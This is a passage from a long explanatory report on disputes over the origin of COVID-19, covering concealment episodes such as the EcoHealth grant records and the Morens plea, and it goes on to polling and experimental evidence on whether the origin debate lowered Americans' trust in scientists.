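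Some poll results reflect the sponsor's wording more than public opinion. *Poll*, an item on the conservative news site Townhall, reports a September 2021 survey of 1,000 adults commissioned by the White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against government-funded animal experiments. The questionnaire first told respondents that scientists had sent US tax dollars to Wuhan for "dangerous coronavirus experiments" and had then refused to answer questions from Congress. It next asked about subpoenas for scientists who had worked with a laboratory "that many experts believe may have caused the pandemic". Support was 75% among both Democrats and Republicans. Because the question was about testimony, the result does not show whether people would accept the research, and the introduction makes it weak evidence of support for subpoenas too.

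Pollsters seem not to have asked Americans about the July 2026 ban on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and no one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to different explanations of such research. Researchers have measured opinion on other contested science in more detail. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HGE Topline Report* (2026), on human gene editing, found that the public sees both benefits and drawbacks, and that support for research funding varies by political ideology, religion and education. A companion survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether engaging with the public helps scientists identify research that should stop because it crosses moral boundaries, and 50.9% at least somewhat agreed. Answers hardly differed between the technologies in the survey, which did not include pathogen research.

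After five years of argument, most likely voters are still unfamiliar with gain-of-function research. In a May 2026 poll of 1,060 likely voters (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2026), 15% said they were very familiar with it, 23% somewhat familiar, 26% not very familiar and 29% not at all familiar. The pollsters did not ask whether the government should fund or ban it. Their other questions were about Fauci's truthfulness, a possible cover-up by US officials and the side effects of vaccines.

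## What was withheld or disputed in the debate over the pandemic's origin?

Pollsters who ask about a cover-up are asking about at least nine separate disputes. One has ended in a guilty plea, another is mostly about what a phrase means, and the people involved had different reasons for keeping quiet. The table sorts the disputes by the forms of withholding described earlier. None involved a secret program, since NIH listed the grant at the center of the debate in a public database years before the pandemic.

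| Episode | Form | Established | Disputed or only alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoHealth's NIH grant, from 2014 | Undisclosed fact | An annual report reached NIH nearly two years late | Whether EcoHealth reported a worrying result in time |
| DEFUSE proposal, 2018 | Undisclosed fact | EcoHealth proposed risky work and the funder refused | Whether anyone did the work anyway |
| *Lancet* statement, 2020 | Undisclosed interest | The organizer had funded the Wuhan institute | Whether he hid this on purpose |
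| "Proximal Origin" paper, 2020 | Undisclosed doubts | Its authors had privately taken a laboratory accident seriously | Whether the paper misstated their views |
| Sequences withdrawn from an NIH archive, 2020 | Removed record | NIH removed them at the researchers' request | Why the researchers asked |
| Chinese records of early cases, markets and laboratories | Undisclosed facts | WHO asked for them and did not get them | What they would show |
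| Testimony on gain-of-function funding, 2021 | Disputed description | NIH funded the experiments | What to call them |
| David Morens's emails, from 2020 | Hidden records | He pleaded guilty to conspiracy | Whether the scheme kept evidence about the virus from the public |
| Anthony Fauci's alleged cover-up | Alleged false statements | No court has found one | Fauci denies it |

### The Wuhan grant and its missing reports

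In 2014 NIAID gave EcoHealth Alliance a grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence". EcoHealth and its partners collected viruses from bats in China and studied which of them might infect people. Over five years EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money on to the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a subaward. Few people outside the field had heard of the arrangement until April 2020, when NIH terminated the grant because of allegations that the pandemic virus had come from the Wuhan institute.

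The grant was public, but not the result of one experiment in Wuhan, in which mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The grant required EcoHealth to alert NIH promptly if a modified virus grew much better than expected, so that officials could decide whether the work needed more safeguards. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the grant records and published them in September 2021. The next month Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's second-ranking official, wrote to Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report the result right away.

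EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in its April 2018 progress report and that nobody at NIH had raised a concern. If so, NIH had the result on file for more than three years before complaining that it had not been told. The following year's report is harder to defend. It was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021, when the Wuhan work was already being argued over worldwide. EcoHealth said it was late because NIH's online system had locked it out, which NIH disputed.

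Tabak added that the viruses studied under the grant were genetically too distant from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have been its source. That answers the charge that this experiment produced the pandemic virus, but it doesn't rule out an origin in viruses the Wuhan institute may have held and never reported to its American partner.

In January 2023, the HHS inspector general faulted both NIH and EcoHealth for poor monitoring after an audit of about $8 million in awards. The auditors reported that NIH had not sent the research for the department's special outside review because its staff had concluded that the work did not meet the criteria. They found that EcoHealth could not obtain the Wuhan records NIH had asked for, and that NIH had terminated the grant without following proper procedures. They also questioned $89,171 of EcoHealth's spending, about 1 percent of the total.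 The auditors were checking grant management and did not investigate the origin of the virus, though people on both sides of that argument have cited them.

Penalties followed slowly. HHS barred the Wuhan institute from its funding for ten years in September 2023, after the institute failed to provide records. It suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, then debarred the nonprofit and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years in January 2025. EcoHealth rejected the accusations. Debarment is an administrative decision that requires less proof than a criminal conviction. HHS based EcoHealth's debarment on missing reports and weak supervision, so officials did not have to decide whether anyone had lied.

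### The rejected proposal

EcoHealth had also left a grant proposal out of the public discussion, though it had no legal duty to report it. In March 2018 it applied for about $14 million from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military. Its partners in the proposal, called DEFUSE, included the Wuhan institute and American virologists. They wanted to find bat coronaviruses that might infect people and develop ways to protect the bats from them. They also proposed altering viruses to learn what made them more infectious, and one proposed alteration resembled a feature that distinguishes SARS-CoV-2 from its closest known relatives.

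DARPA turned the proposal down, partly because its reviewers thought the applicants had not adequately addressed the risks of gain-of-function work. The public learned of the proposal only in September 2021, when DRASTIC, a loose group of online investigators, published leaked documents. By then, Daszak had served on the joint WHO and Chinese mission that went to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the virus's origin. In early 2024, U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that obtains documents through public records requests, released drafts with the applicants' comments. In one, Daszak suggested playing down the Chinese side of the project to make DARPA more comfortable with it.

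Daszak says nobody did the work because DARPA did not fund it. No public record contradicts him. Critics are not satisfied because scientists sometimes begin work before applying for money, or find the money elsewhere. The laboratory notebooks that might show whether the work was done are in Wuhan.

Scientists do not normally have to announce unfunded proposals. But by 2021 Daszak was helping to judge whether a laboratory in Wuhan could have had any part in the pandemic, and he had earlier proposed altering coronaviruses with that laboratory. People relying on his judgment would have wanted to know about the proposal whether or not the work took place.

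### Public certainty and private doubt

Daszak also organized the February 2020 *Lancet* statement, which Bahry criticized for undisclosed interests. Twenty-seven scientists signed it and declared no competing interests. In November 2020 U.S. Right to Know published emails showing that Daszak had drafted the text and did not want readers to be able to trace it to any one organization. In June 2021 *The Lancet* acknowledged that readers had questioned the declaration and published a longer one in which Daszak described EcoHealth's work in China. He added that neither he nor EcoHealth had received money from the Chinese government.

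The omission is therefore admitted in effect, though not wholeheartedly. The emails make it less likely that he simply forgot, because they show that he had thought about how the statement's source would look. Defenders point out that the rumors that month included claims of a biological weapon, which the signers had good reason to reject. However, the statement did not separate those claims from the more ordinary possibility of a laboratory accident, and many journalists took it as an answer to both.

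A second publication, *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, carried more scientific weight. Five scientists published it in *Nature Medicine* on March 17, 2020. They argued from its genome that the virus had not been deliberately constructed, and wrote that they did not find any laboratory-based scenario plausible.

They were less certain in private. On January 31 the lead author, Kristian Andersen, had emailed Fauci that some features of the genome might look engineered. The next day several of the future authors discussed this on a conference call with Fauci and Francis Collins, then NIH's director. Officials released Andersen's email under a records request in June 2021, and a House subcommittee published many of the authors' chat messages in July 2023. In early February Andersen had told his colleagues that an accidental escape was highly likely. In mid-April, a month after publication,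 he still had not fully ruled out a role for laboratory work.

Andersen testified in 2023 that he and his colleagues had changed their minds as they studied the virus and learned of related coronaviruses in other animals. He denied that Fauci or Collins had directed their conclusions. In a July 2025 University of Sydney article, *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic*, some of the authors defended their work again and blamed false balance in reporting for feeding conspiracy theories.

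Most of what critics quote fits this account. Scientists are supposed to raise alarming possibilities with colleagues and drop them when the evidence turns, and they would do so less if they expected every early guess to become a congressional exhibit. The April message is the exception because it came after the paper, and it suggests that the published sentence on laboratory scenarios was firmer than the lead author's own view. Although the authors withheld doubt, the data behind their main argument were public, so any virologist could examine the same genome and disagree with them.

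### Data that outsiders could not see

Missing data harm the inquiry more than missing opinions because nobody else can supply the data. In June 2021 Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary virologist, reported that early genetic sequences from patients in Wuhan were missing from an NIH archive. Chinese researchers had deposited them in March 2020 and asked NIH to withdraw them about three months later. Bloom recovered copies of the files from cloud storage and reconstructed parts of 13 sequences.

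NIH confirmed the withdrawal and explained that researchers who submit data have the right to remove them. The researchers had told NIH that they were moving the data to another database. A Chinese health official later said that the journal publishing the study had cut the sentence saying where the data were, so the researchers thought they no longer needed to keep them there. The published paper also listed the important mutations, which would be odd if the aim was to hide them.

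Bloom thought the sequences were most likely removed to obscure their existence, though his reconstruction did not favor either origin. It suggested that samples from the market where many early patients had worked or shopped did not represent all the virus then circulating in Wuhan. The motive for the admitted removal is disputed, and the surviving sequences matter mainly because they suggest that others may be missing.

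The larger gap is in China, which, according to WHO (2025), has not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from people infected early in the pandemic, detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. WHO also asked for the health records of laboratory staff, according to its advisers in *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025).

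Some data were public only briefly. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from swabs taken three years earlier at the Huanan Seafood Market, the Wuhan market linked to many of the first known cases. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed the files, and other researchers downloaded them. After they contacted the Chinese team, the files disappeared from view. The data showed genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples that also contained the virus.

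China's government maintains that it has shared information openly and that investigators should now look elsewhere, including in the United States, but its refusals are documented. Other governments have also held back information. WHO's advisers asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports, and had not received everything they needed when they finished. They had no original raw data from any source.

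### A denial that depended on a definition

On May 11, 2021, Fauci told a Senate hearing that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. In July, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused him of lying to Congress. Fauci replied that qualified staff at every level had judged that the research was not gain-of-function.

The staff were applying a 2017 government policy that covered work reasonably expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. They placed the Wuhan experiments outside the policy because the bat viruses involved had never been known to infect people. Paul was using the words in their dictionary sense, to mean that researchers had given a virus new parts and it had made mice sicker.

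In May 2024, a House subcommittee asked Tabak whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan through EcoHealth. He answered that it depended on the definition, and that NIH had done so in the generic sense but not in the sense regulators used.

The dispute over this description does not show that Fauci's first answer served his listeners well. He could have briefly explained that NIH had paid for experiments altering bat viruses and that its staff had judged them to fall outside the rules. Others could then have criticized that judgment, and he could have defended it. Instead he gave a flat denial. The grant documents cannot show whether he meant to mislead his listeners.

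### The Morens case

David Morens is the only person in these episodes who has admitted a crime. He advised NIAID's leaders from 2006 to 2022, and his work included gathering facts about COVID-19 from scientists for the leaders' briefings to the president, Congress and the public. He was also a friend of Daszak's.

The Justice Department's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* alleges that, after NIH terminated the bat coronavirus grant, Morens and two others agreed to get it restored and to counter the idea that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Expecting Freedom of Information Act requests for their emails, they allegedly agreed in writing to use Morens's personal Gmail account, which a search of NIH's system would miss. Prosecutors say they used the account to exchange non-public NIH information, edit letters that the grantee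 was sending to NIH's leaders, and pass messages to a senior NIAID official.

Prosecutors also alleged that one of the other two, whom the indictment does not name, sent wine to Morens's home to thank him for his "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". They alleged that Morens then proposed to earn it by writing a commentary in a medical journal arguing for a natural origin.

House Republicans obtained the emails in an investigation and published many of them in 2024. In one, Morens wrote that he had learned how to make emails disappear after a records request arrived but before the search started. He told Congress that year that he had not tried to evade the law. A federal grand jury charged him with five counts in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Ex-adviser at Fauci's NIAID indicted for allegedly attempting to hide records*.

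On August 18 he pleaded guilty to one of the charges, conspiracy. The plea contradicts his testimony to Congress. His lawyer said he had taken responsibility for what he did. The Associated Press reported that Judge Paula Xinis scheduled sentencing for November 12, 2026, and that he faced a maximum of five years in prison. News outlets do not seem to have reported a sentence or a postponement by early December.

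People disagree about what the prosecution means. In NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026), Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called prosecuting scientists "a classic authoritarian tactic", though she would not discuss this case. Robert Fisher, a Boston lawyer who is not involved in the case, thought the charges looked solid. Both could be right, since an administration may be eager to prosecute scientists and still have a sound case against one of them.

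The plea establishes that Morens, a senior official, conspired to keep communications about coronavirus grants out of reach of the public records laws. This is the clearest case of concealment in the debate, since he knew the public had a right to request the records and arranged for searches not to find them. The plea does not establish the larger charge by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, that the purpose was to suppress alternative theories of the virus's origin. Morens wanted a friend's grant restored and thought the laboratory theory was wrong, and these motives would have been enough to explain the concealment.

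### The pursuit of Fauci

The indictment refers to "Senior NIAID Official 1", who received information from Morens through a back channel and briefed the president. Fauci led NIAID at the time, but prosecutors did not charge him in the Morens case. He has denied any cover-up. In 2024 he told a House subcommittee that it was preposterous to accuse him of using grant money to make scientists change their minds.

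The accusations grew in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, declassified documents that her office published under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. She accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments of the virus's origin and of lying to Congress in 2024, when he denied discussing viral research with intelligence officials.

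Some of the documents fit that account poorly. In a July 2021 email among the papers from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), an official considering outside reviewers for the origins assessment wrote "Not Fauci". The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials thought people would see him as having a conflict of interest. He could still have influenced the assessment in some other way, but if he had been steering it, the people writing it would have been less likely to worry about how his name would look.

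In another released document, from 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, listed four conditions that a laboratory origin would have required, including access to a closely related virus and a safety failure. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* emphasizes that the analysts thought the Wuhan institute had the capabilities for such a scenario, but also reports that they did not conclude that a leak had occurred.

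Fauci's personal diaries became public in July 2026, and Paul made them part of his case. A diary can be good evidence of what a person believed on a given day, which matters if he is accused of saying something else in public. It is weaker evidence about events he did not witness, and for Fauci those include everything that happened in Wuhan in 2019. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist quoted in Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), thought the focus on such notes was meant to sow distrust in scientists. Whether the origin debate actually reduced trust is a separate question.

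Fauci appeared before Paul's committee on July 29 and invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to give evidence against oneself. *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* (Brandenburg, 2026), a commentary that opposes prosecuting him, counts more than 100 invocations. Paul argued that the right did not apply because President Biden had pardoned Fauci in January 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt* (2026) reported. But a pardon covers only past acts, so if Fauci had testified in 2026 and prosecutors had judged an answer false, they could have charged him with a new crime. Paul had also repeatedly threatened to put him behind bars. A refusal to answer in those circumstances reveals little about guilt, though it leaves the public without his answers.

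On August 6 the committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. Gary Peters of Michigan, its senior Democrat, objected that criminal contempt punishes a witness without making him answer (Michigan Public, 2026). Paul's resolution avoided a vote of the full Senate by directing Vice President Vance to certify the matter to federal prosecutors. By late August the effort had slowed. Mediaite's *GOP Push to Prosecute Fauci Stalls*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump administration officials doubted the procedure was sound enough to support an indictment. Brandenburg still treated the Justice Department's decision as open on September 21, and no charge appears to have followed since.

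An earlier deadline had also passed on May 11, 2026, when the five-year limit expired for charging Fauci with perjury over his May 2021 testimony. Republican lawmakers had pressed the department to charge him by then, according to Zeale (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *Is Rand Paul's wish to prosecute Fauci finally going to come true?*, Paul conceded that the pardon was an obstacle and said he wanted to challenge it in court. No jury has therefore considered whether the 2021 answer was a lie or a narrow use of a definition, and perhaps none ever will.

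### Where the origin question stands

Most virologists who study the question favor a natural origin, in which the virus reached people from animals, over a laboratory origin, in which it reached them through research activity. Two 2022 studies in *Science* found that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market, and the researchers argued that an outbreak starting at the laboratory would have spread outward from the laboratory instead. A 2024 study in *Cell* traced the virus and animals able to catch it to the same part of the market. Michigan Public reported that Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on these studies, put the odds of such a cluster arising by coincidence at 1 in 10,000.

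That figure is only as reliable as the list of early cases. If doctors in Wuhan looked hardest for patients with a link to the market, the map would show a cluster there wherever the outbreak began. Worobey and his colleagues thought this bias could not explain the pattern, partly because patients with no known link to the market also lived near it. The most direct evidence for a market origin would be an infected animal from the market or the farms that supplied it, and no one has found one.

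WHO's advisory group was more guarded in June 2025. It judged a natural origin to be the best-supported hypothesis, but could not say when, where or how the virus first infected people. The group thought the Huanan market clearly helped the virus spread early on, but that an infected person or animal might have brought it there. It found no scientific evidence favoring deliberate laboratory manipulation of the virus over natural evolution, and wrote that it could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident without more information from Wuhan.

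Of the group's 27 members, three asked not to be listed as authors and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. The remaining 23 repeated the conclusion in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. They wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source.

US intelligence agencies are more divided. In 2023 they jointly reported having no direct evidence of an incident at the Wuhan institute that caused the pandemic, but they could not rule one out, according to ThePrint's *No direct evidence linking Covid-19 and 'incident' at China's Wuhan lab*. At that time the FBI favored a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence, while several other agencies leaned toward a natural origin, also with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, also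 favored a laboratory origin with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the change was not based on new intelligence.

"Low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, so an agency can think one origin more likely and admit that it may well be wrong. In 2025, however, the White House replaced government web pages on COVID-19 with one presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin.

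### Why hidden records do not show where the virus came from

People who hide records usually have something to hide, but it may not be what worries the public most. Hiding records is evidence for a laboratory origin only to the extent that people would be more likely to do it if the virus had come from a laboratory than if it had come from an animal.

An example with invented numbers shows how much Morens's concealment of his emails should change someone's view of the virus's origin. Suppose she starts out thinking an animal origin and a laboratory origin equally likely. She thinks an adviser in his position would hide his emails 50% of the time if the virus came from an animal, since he would still have a friend to help, a grant to save and hostile politicians to avoid, and 60% of the time if it came from a laboratory. Learning that he hid them should raise her estimate of a laboratory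 origin from 50% to about 55% (60 divided by 110). A guilty plea makes her more certain that he hid the emails, but it does not make hiding them stronger evidence of a laboratory origin.

Morens was also in a poor position to know the answer, because he worked in Maryland and learned about Wuhan from other people. Fauci and the *Lancet* signers also relied on other people for information about Wuhan, and so did "Proximal Origin". These scientists could hide their interests, doubts and conversations, but as far as anyone has shown, they had no record of how the first person became infected.

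The Wuhan institute's staff would know whether a colleague had fallen ill or whether a matching virus had been in the freezer, so their silence ought to count for more than the silence of people without that knowledge. How much more depends on how often an innocent laboratory under the same government would also withhold its records. Suppose that an institute with an accident to hide would withhold its records 95% of the time. If innocent institutes withheld theirs only 10% of the time, a refusal would raise someone's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to about 90%. If officials blocked the release of almost any sensitive record, so that innocent institutes refused 80% of the time, the same refusal would raise the estimate only to 54%.

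China's conduct fits the second case better than the first. It has withheld records about both the laboratories and the markets, and the market records might confirm a natural origin. Officials had reason to be embarrassed by a natural origin as well as a laboratory one, since live wild animals were on sale in the middle of a large city seventeen years after the outbreak of SARS, a related disease that had been traced to the animal trade.

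Concealment can still make the evidence about the pandemic's origin less reliable. The list of early cases came from Chinese authorities, and WHO's advisers could not check it against raw data. If officials left out patients who lived far from the market, the cluster would look tighter than it was, and the case for a natural origin would be weaker. If they removed animals or destroyed samples before anyone could test them, the absence of an infected animal would be a weaker objection to a natural origin. A person who distrusts the Chinese data therefore has reason to be less certain, but no clear reason to move toward either side.

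A stored sample from an infected farm animal, carrying an ancestor of the pandemic virus, would come close to proving a natural origin, as would a 2019 laboratory notebook describing the virus or its immediate parent for a laboratory origin. The American emails, diaries and grant reports released so far contain neither kind of evidence.

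## Did trust in scientists fall because of the origin debate?

Americans' confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic, and it fell most among Republicans, who are also the most likely to think the virus came from a laboratory. People on both sides of the origin debate connect the decline to beliefs about the virus's origin, though they disagree about who is to blame. The survey evidence for this connection is weaker than one might expect, mainly because of when confidence fell.

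### How far confidence fell

Since 2016, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". In April 2020, 87% had a great deal or a fair amount. The newest figure, 77% in October 2025, comes from the center's 2026 report, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* The party columns below include people who lean toward a party.

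| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| November 2020 | 84% | 77% | 91% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 63% | 90% |
| September 2022 | 77% | 63% | 89% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% |
| October 2024 | 76% | 66% | 88% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% |

The decline stopped in 2023, and confidence has since regained four of the 14 points it lost. Whether it has fallen overall depends on the starting date. Pew Research Center's readings begin in 2016 at 76% and had climbed to 86% by January 2019, before the pandemic. President Trump wrote in a 2025 executive order that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years. He was right, but confidence was still one point higher than in 2016.

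Some of the confidence people expressed in 2020 was probably goodwill that would have faded anyway. Germany had a similar surge. In *An anchor in troubled times*, a study of German opinion, around 50% of people trusted science and research before the pandemic (46% in September 2019). That share jumped in April 2020, and average trust had slipped somewhat by November.

The General Social Survey has asked Americans since the 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running "the scientific community". Pearson (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The surprising truth about trust in science*, reports that the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024. The share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022. So the typical change was from a great deal of confidence to some, and few people moved to hardly any.

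Lupia, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, compared the surveys and concluded that confidence had fallen across American institutions, with science losing a similar amount or less. This slightly understates the loss for scientists. Between April 2020 and October 2023, scientists lost 14 points in Pew's surveys, more than the military, the police, religious leaders, journalists, business leaders or elected officials. But they started from a higher level than any of these groups, and their proportional loss was about average.

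Confidence in public school principals fell even more than confidence in scientists, by about 17 points, from 83% to 66%. Principals were not accused of hiding the virus's origin, but they had to close schools and enforce mask rules.

### The split between the parties

Almost all of the lasting fall was among Republicans. Their trust fell from 85% to 63% in twenty months and has stayed within a few points of that since, well below the 82% recorded in January 2019, before the pandemic. Democrats ended about where they began. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, dropped to 37% by 2023 and was back at 44% in October 2025.

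The gap between the parties is older than the pandemic. Pearson dates it to about 2005 to 2010 in the General Social Survey. James Druckman, a political scientist she interviewed, thinks part of it comes from people changing parties. Religious people, who have long trusted science less, moved toward the Republicans, while university graduates moved toward the Democrats. This shift helps explain why there was a gap, but it is too slow to account for a drop of 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021.

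Party also affects other opinions about science. In October 2025 about two thirds of Democrats thought the United States was losing ground in scientific achievements, 28 points more than in 2023, when a Democrat was president. The share of Republicans who thought so fell 12 points. Republicans' confidence in scientists was 66% just before Trump's second election and 65% a year later, so confidence is apparently less sensitive to who is president.

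### Evidence from other countries

If the American revelations about grants and emails caused the fall, trust should have fallen less in countries further from them. Britain does not fit this well. Pearson reports a survey, published in April 2026 by the research charity Wellcome and the campaign group More in Common, in which 84% of people in Britain had at least some trust in science, but the share who trusted it "a lot" had fallen from 63% in 2020 to 34%. In another survey, published in January 2026 by the government's research funding agency, only 40% thought that the information they hear about science is generally true.

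That is a steep loss of strong trust in a country that held no Senate hearings on the Wuhan grant. But Britain is an imperfect comparison, because the American news reached British readers and British scientists were involved in the story. Bahry notes that the director of the Wellcome Trust took part in the February 2020 call about whether the virus might have been engineered. Britain also had lockdowns and a mass vaccination campaign, and goodwill faded there after 2020 as well.

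The broadest evidence comes from a survey by Cologna, Mede and colleagues of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023. Its twelve questions covered scientists' competence, integrity, openness and concern for others. The average score was 3.6 out of 5, which the researchers called moderately high, and the United States ranked in the top third. These results are evidence against a worldwide collapse in trust, but a single survey cannot show whether trust was higher before. Two other findings are relevant to the United States. People rated scientists lower on openness than on their other qualities. People on the political right also trusted scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and Britain, while in Indonesia and Malaysia the pattern was reversed or absent. Mede attributes the differences between countries to political leaders with different agendas encouraging skepticism among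 their own voters.

### Belief in a laboratory origin

The origin debate could have changed confidence in scientists only if people were following it, and some Americans believed the laboratory theory very early. When Pew asked in March 2020 how the virus had most likely come about, about 43% of respondents chose nature and 29% thought it was made in a laboratory, either on purpose (23%) or by accident (6%).

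The polling company YouGov, working with *The Economist*, has asked the broader question of whether the virus originated from a laboratory in China. Someone who thinks a researcher caught a natural virus from a stored sample can say yes to this, but would not have chosen "made in a laboratory" in Pew's survey. In May 2020, 54% said it was definitely or probably true. The figure was 59% a year later and 66% in early 2023.

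Belief in a laboratory origin has since declined. Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* reports a YouGov poll of 1,660 adults in May 2025, in which 57% thought a laboratory origin was true, 17% thought it was false and 25% were not sure. The share who thought it was true had dropped from 53% to 40% among Democrats and from 85% to 81% among Republicans. The White House had put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the truth a month earlier, so Democrats may have been reacting to who was making the claim. In the same poll, 60% of Americans had little or no trust in what the government says about the origin. The share was also 60% among Republicans, although most of them agreed with the government about the origin.

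This seems to be the most recent poll on the question, and some well-known people have changed their minds since then. Hall (2026) reports in *After years of debate, former COVID response coordinator acknowledges pandemic source* that Ashish Jha, President Biden's former COVID-19 response coordinator, now thinks the virus probably came from a laboratory.

In a May 2026 Rasmussen Reports poll, 63% of likely voters thought it at least somewhat likely that some American officials had been involved in covering up China's role in the pandemic. The share was 78% among Republicans and 53% among Democrats. Seven months earlier, 90% of Democrats had confidence in scientists, so many Democrats must suspect officials of a cover-up and still trust scientists.

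Many Republicans who believe in a laboratory origin also have confidence in scientists. If 81% of Republicans believe in a laboratory origin and 65% have confidence in scientists, then at least 46% must do both, which is more than half of the believers. The two figures come from polls five months apart, so the calculation is rough, but people can clearly believe that the pandemic started in a laboratory and still have confidence in scientists.

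### What happened when researchers assigned the story at random

People who believe in a laboratory origin trust scientists less on average. Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues surveyed 7,000 people in seven European countries in December 2020 for *Outsciencing the scientists* (2023). Respondents who thought the virus had been deliberately released from a laboratory had less than half the odds of trusting scientists, compared with others of similar background. But people who already distrusted scientists would have been quicker to believe in a deliberate release. The survey came before most of the revelations about American grants and emails, so those cannot explain the link.

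Two teams got around this problem in the spring of 2020 by deciding at random who read which story.

For *Framing the Origins of Covid-19* (2020), Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland recruited 1,071 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group read nothing. Another read a short article, laid out like a news story, that traced the virus to bats and a market. A third read an article headlined "Coronavirus Originated in a Chinese Laboratory", and a fourth read a mixture of the two. The laboratory article described offensive weapons research and a "human-created virus", and it conflated the Wuhan Institute of Virology with a different laboratory near the market. The researchers called it a conspiracy theory and told participants at the end that there was no evidence of a weapons program.

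On a scale from 1 (an animal origin) to 7 (a laboratory origin), people who read no article averaged 3.44. The laboratory article raised the average by 0.40 and the animal article lowered it by 0.33. The mixed article raised it by 0.24, which could have been chance. These effects did not differ detectably between Republicans and Democrats.

Bolsen and colleagues did not ask about trust in scientists. Their closest measure was support for government spending on research into animal coronaviruses, also on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of belief in a laboratory origin was associated with 0.22 points less support. The laboratory article raised belief by 0.40 points, so the implied loss of support through that belief is about 0.09 points, which is very small. This may be an overestimate, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs. People who already disliked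 such research may have been more willing to believe that a laboratory was at fault.

The article had a clearer effect on views of health precautions. People who read it rated masks, hand washing and keeping six feet apart 0.26 points less necessary on a seven-point scale than people who read nothing. The mixed article had almost the same effect. A story about the origin of the virus could therefore make people more skeptical of health advice, which makes it harder to separate the origin debate from disputes over pandemic rules.

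Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024), in *Narratives and opinion polarization*, ran a larger experiment a few days later, on May 7 and 8, 2020. They divided 3,086 Americans into three groups of about a thousand. One group read nothing, one read extracts about a laboratory accident, and one read extracts about a natural origin. The extracts came from Fox News and CNN coverage, with the networks' names removed. Participants then divided 100 points among possible causes of the pandemic. Those who had read nothing gave 21 points to a laboratory accident and 62 to nature. The laboratory extracts changed this to about 33 and 51, and the natural-origin extracts to 18 and 70.

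Before that, the participants said how far they agreed that science is improving our lives and that progress should continue rapidly "despite potential ethical and safety concerns". The laboratory story made no detectable difference to their answers. Readers of the natural story were about 3 percentage points more likely to agree completely, but that result was barely statistically significant and was one of six comparisons, so it may be a fluke.

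Antinyan and colleagues treat this statement as a measure of trust in science, but it equally measures risk acceptance, because people who agree with it accept that research should go ahead despite its known dangers. The experiment is therefore the most direct experimental evidence on whether a story about a laboratory accident makes people less willing to accept risky science, and the researchers found no sign that it does. With groups of that size, they would probably have detected a change of about 3 points in the share who agreed completely, but not a smaller one.

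There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. The participants were young, averaging 35 years old, and more liberal and educated than the country as a whole. Conservatives, who turned against scientists in the following year, were underrepresented. Participants had been hearing both stories for months, and the researchers thought one more repetition was unlikely to have a large effect. The accident in the story happened in China, so participants may not have held it against American science. Most importantly, participants read about a laboratory mistake, whereas American scientists and officials are accused of hiding their doubts and interests. Hardly any of this alleged concealment was public in May 2020.

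### The explanations and the calendar

Apart from the general loss of faith in institutions, there are three competing explanations for the decline. Each implies a time when confidence should have dropped, so the table shows changes in Republicans' confidence alongside the news from each period.

| Period between Pew surveys | Change among Republicans | News about the origin debate | Other events |
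|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2020 | −8 points | NIH ends the Wuhan grant | Lockdowns, masks, school closures |
| November 2020 to December 2021 | −14 | Andersen's email to Fauci, grant records, the DEFUSE proposal | Vaccines and mandates, a new president |
| December 2021 to October 2023 | −2 | Audit of EcoHealth, private messages about "Proximal Origin" | Most restrictions end |
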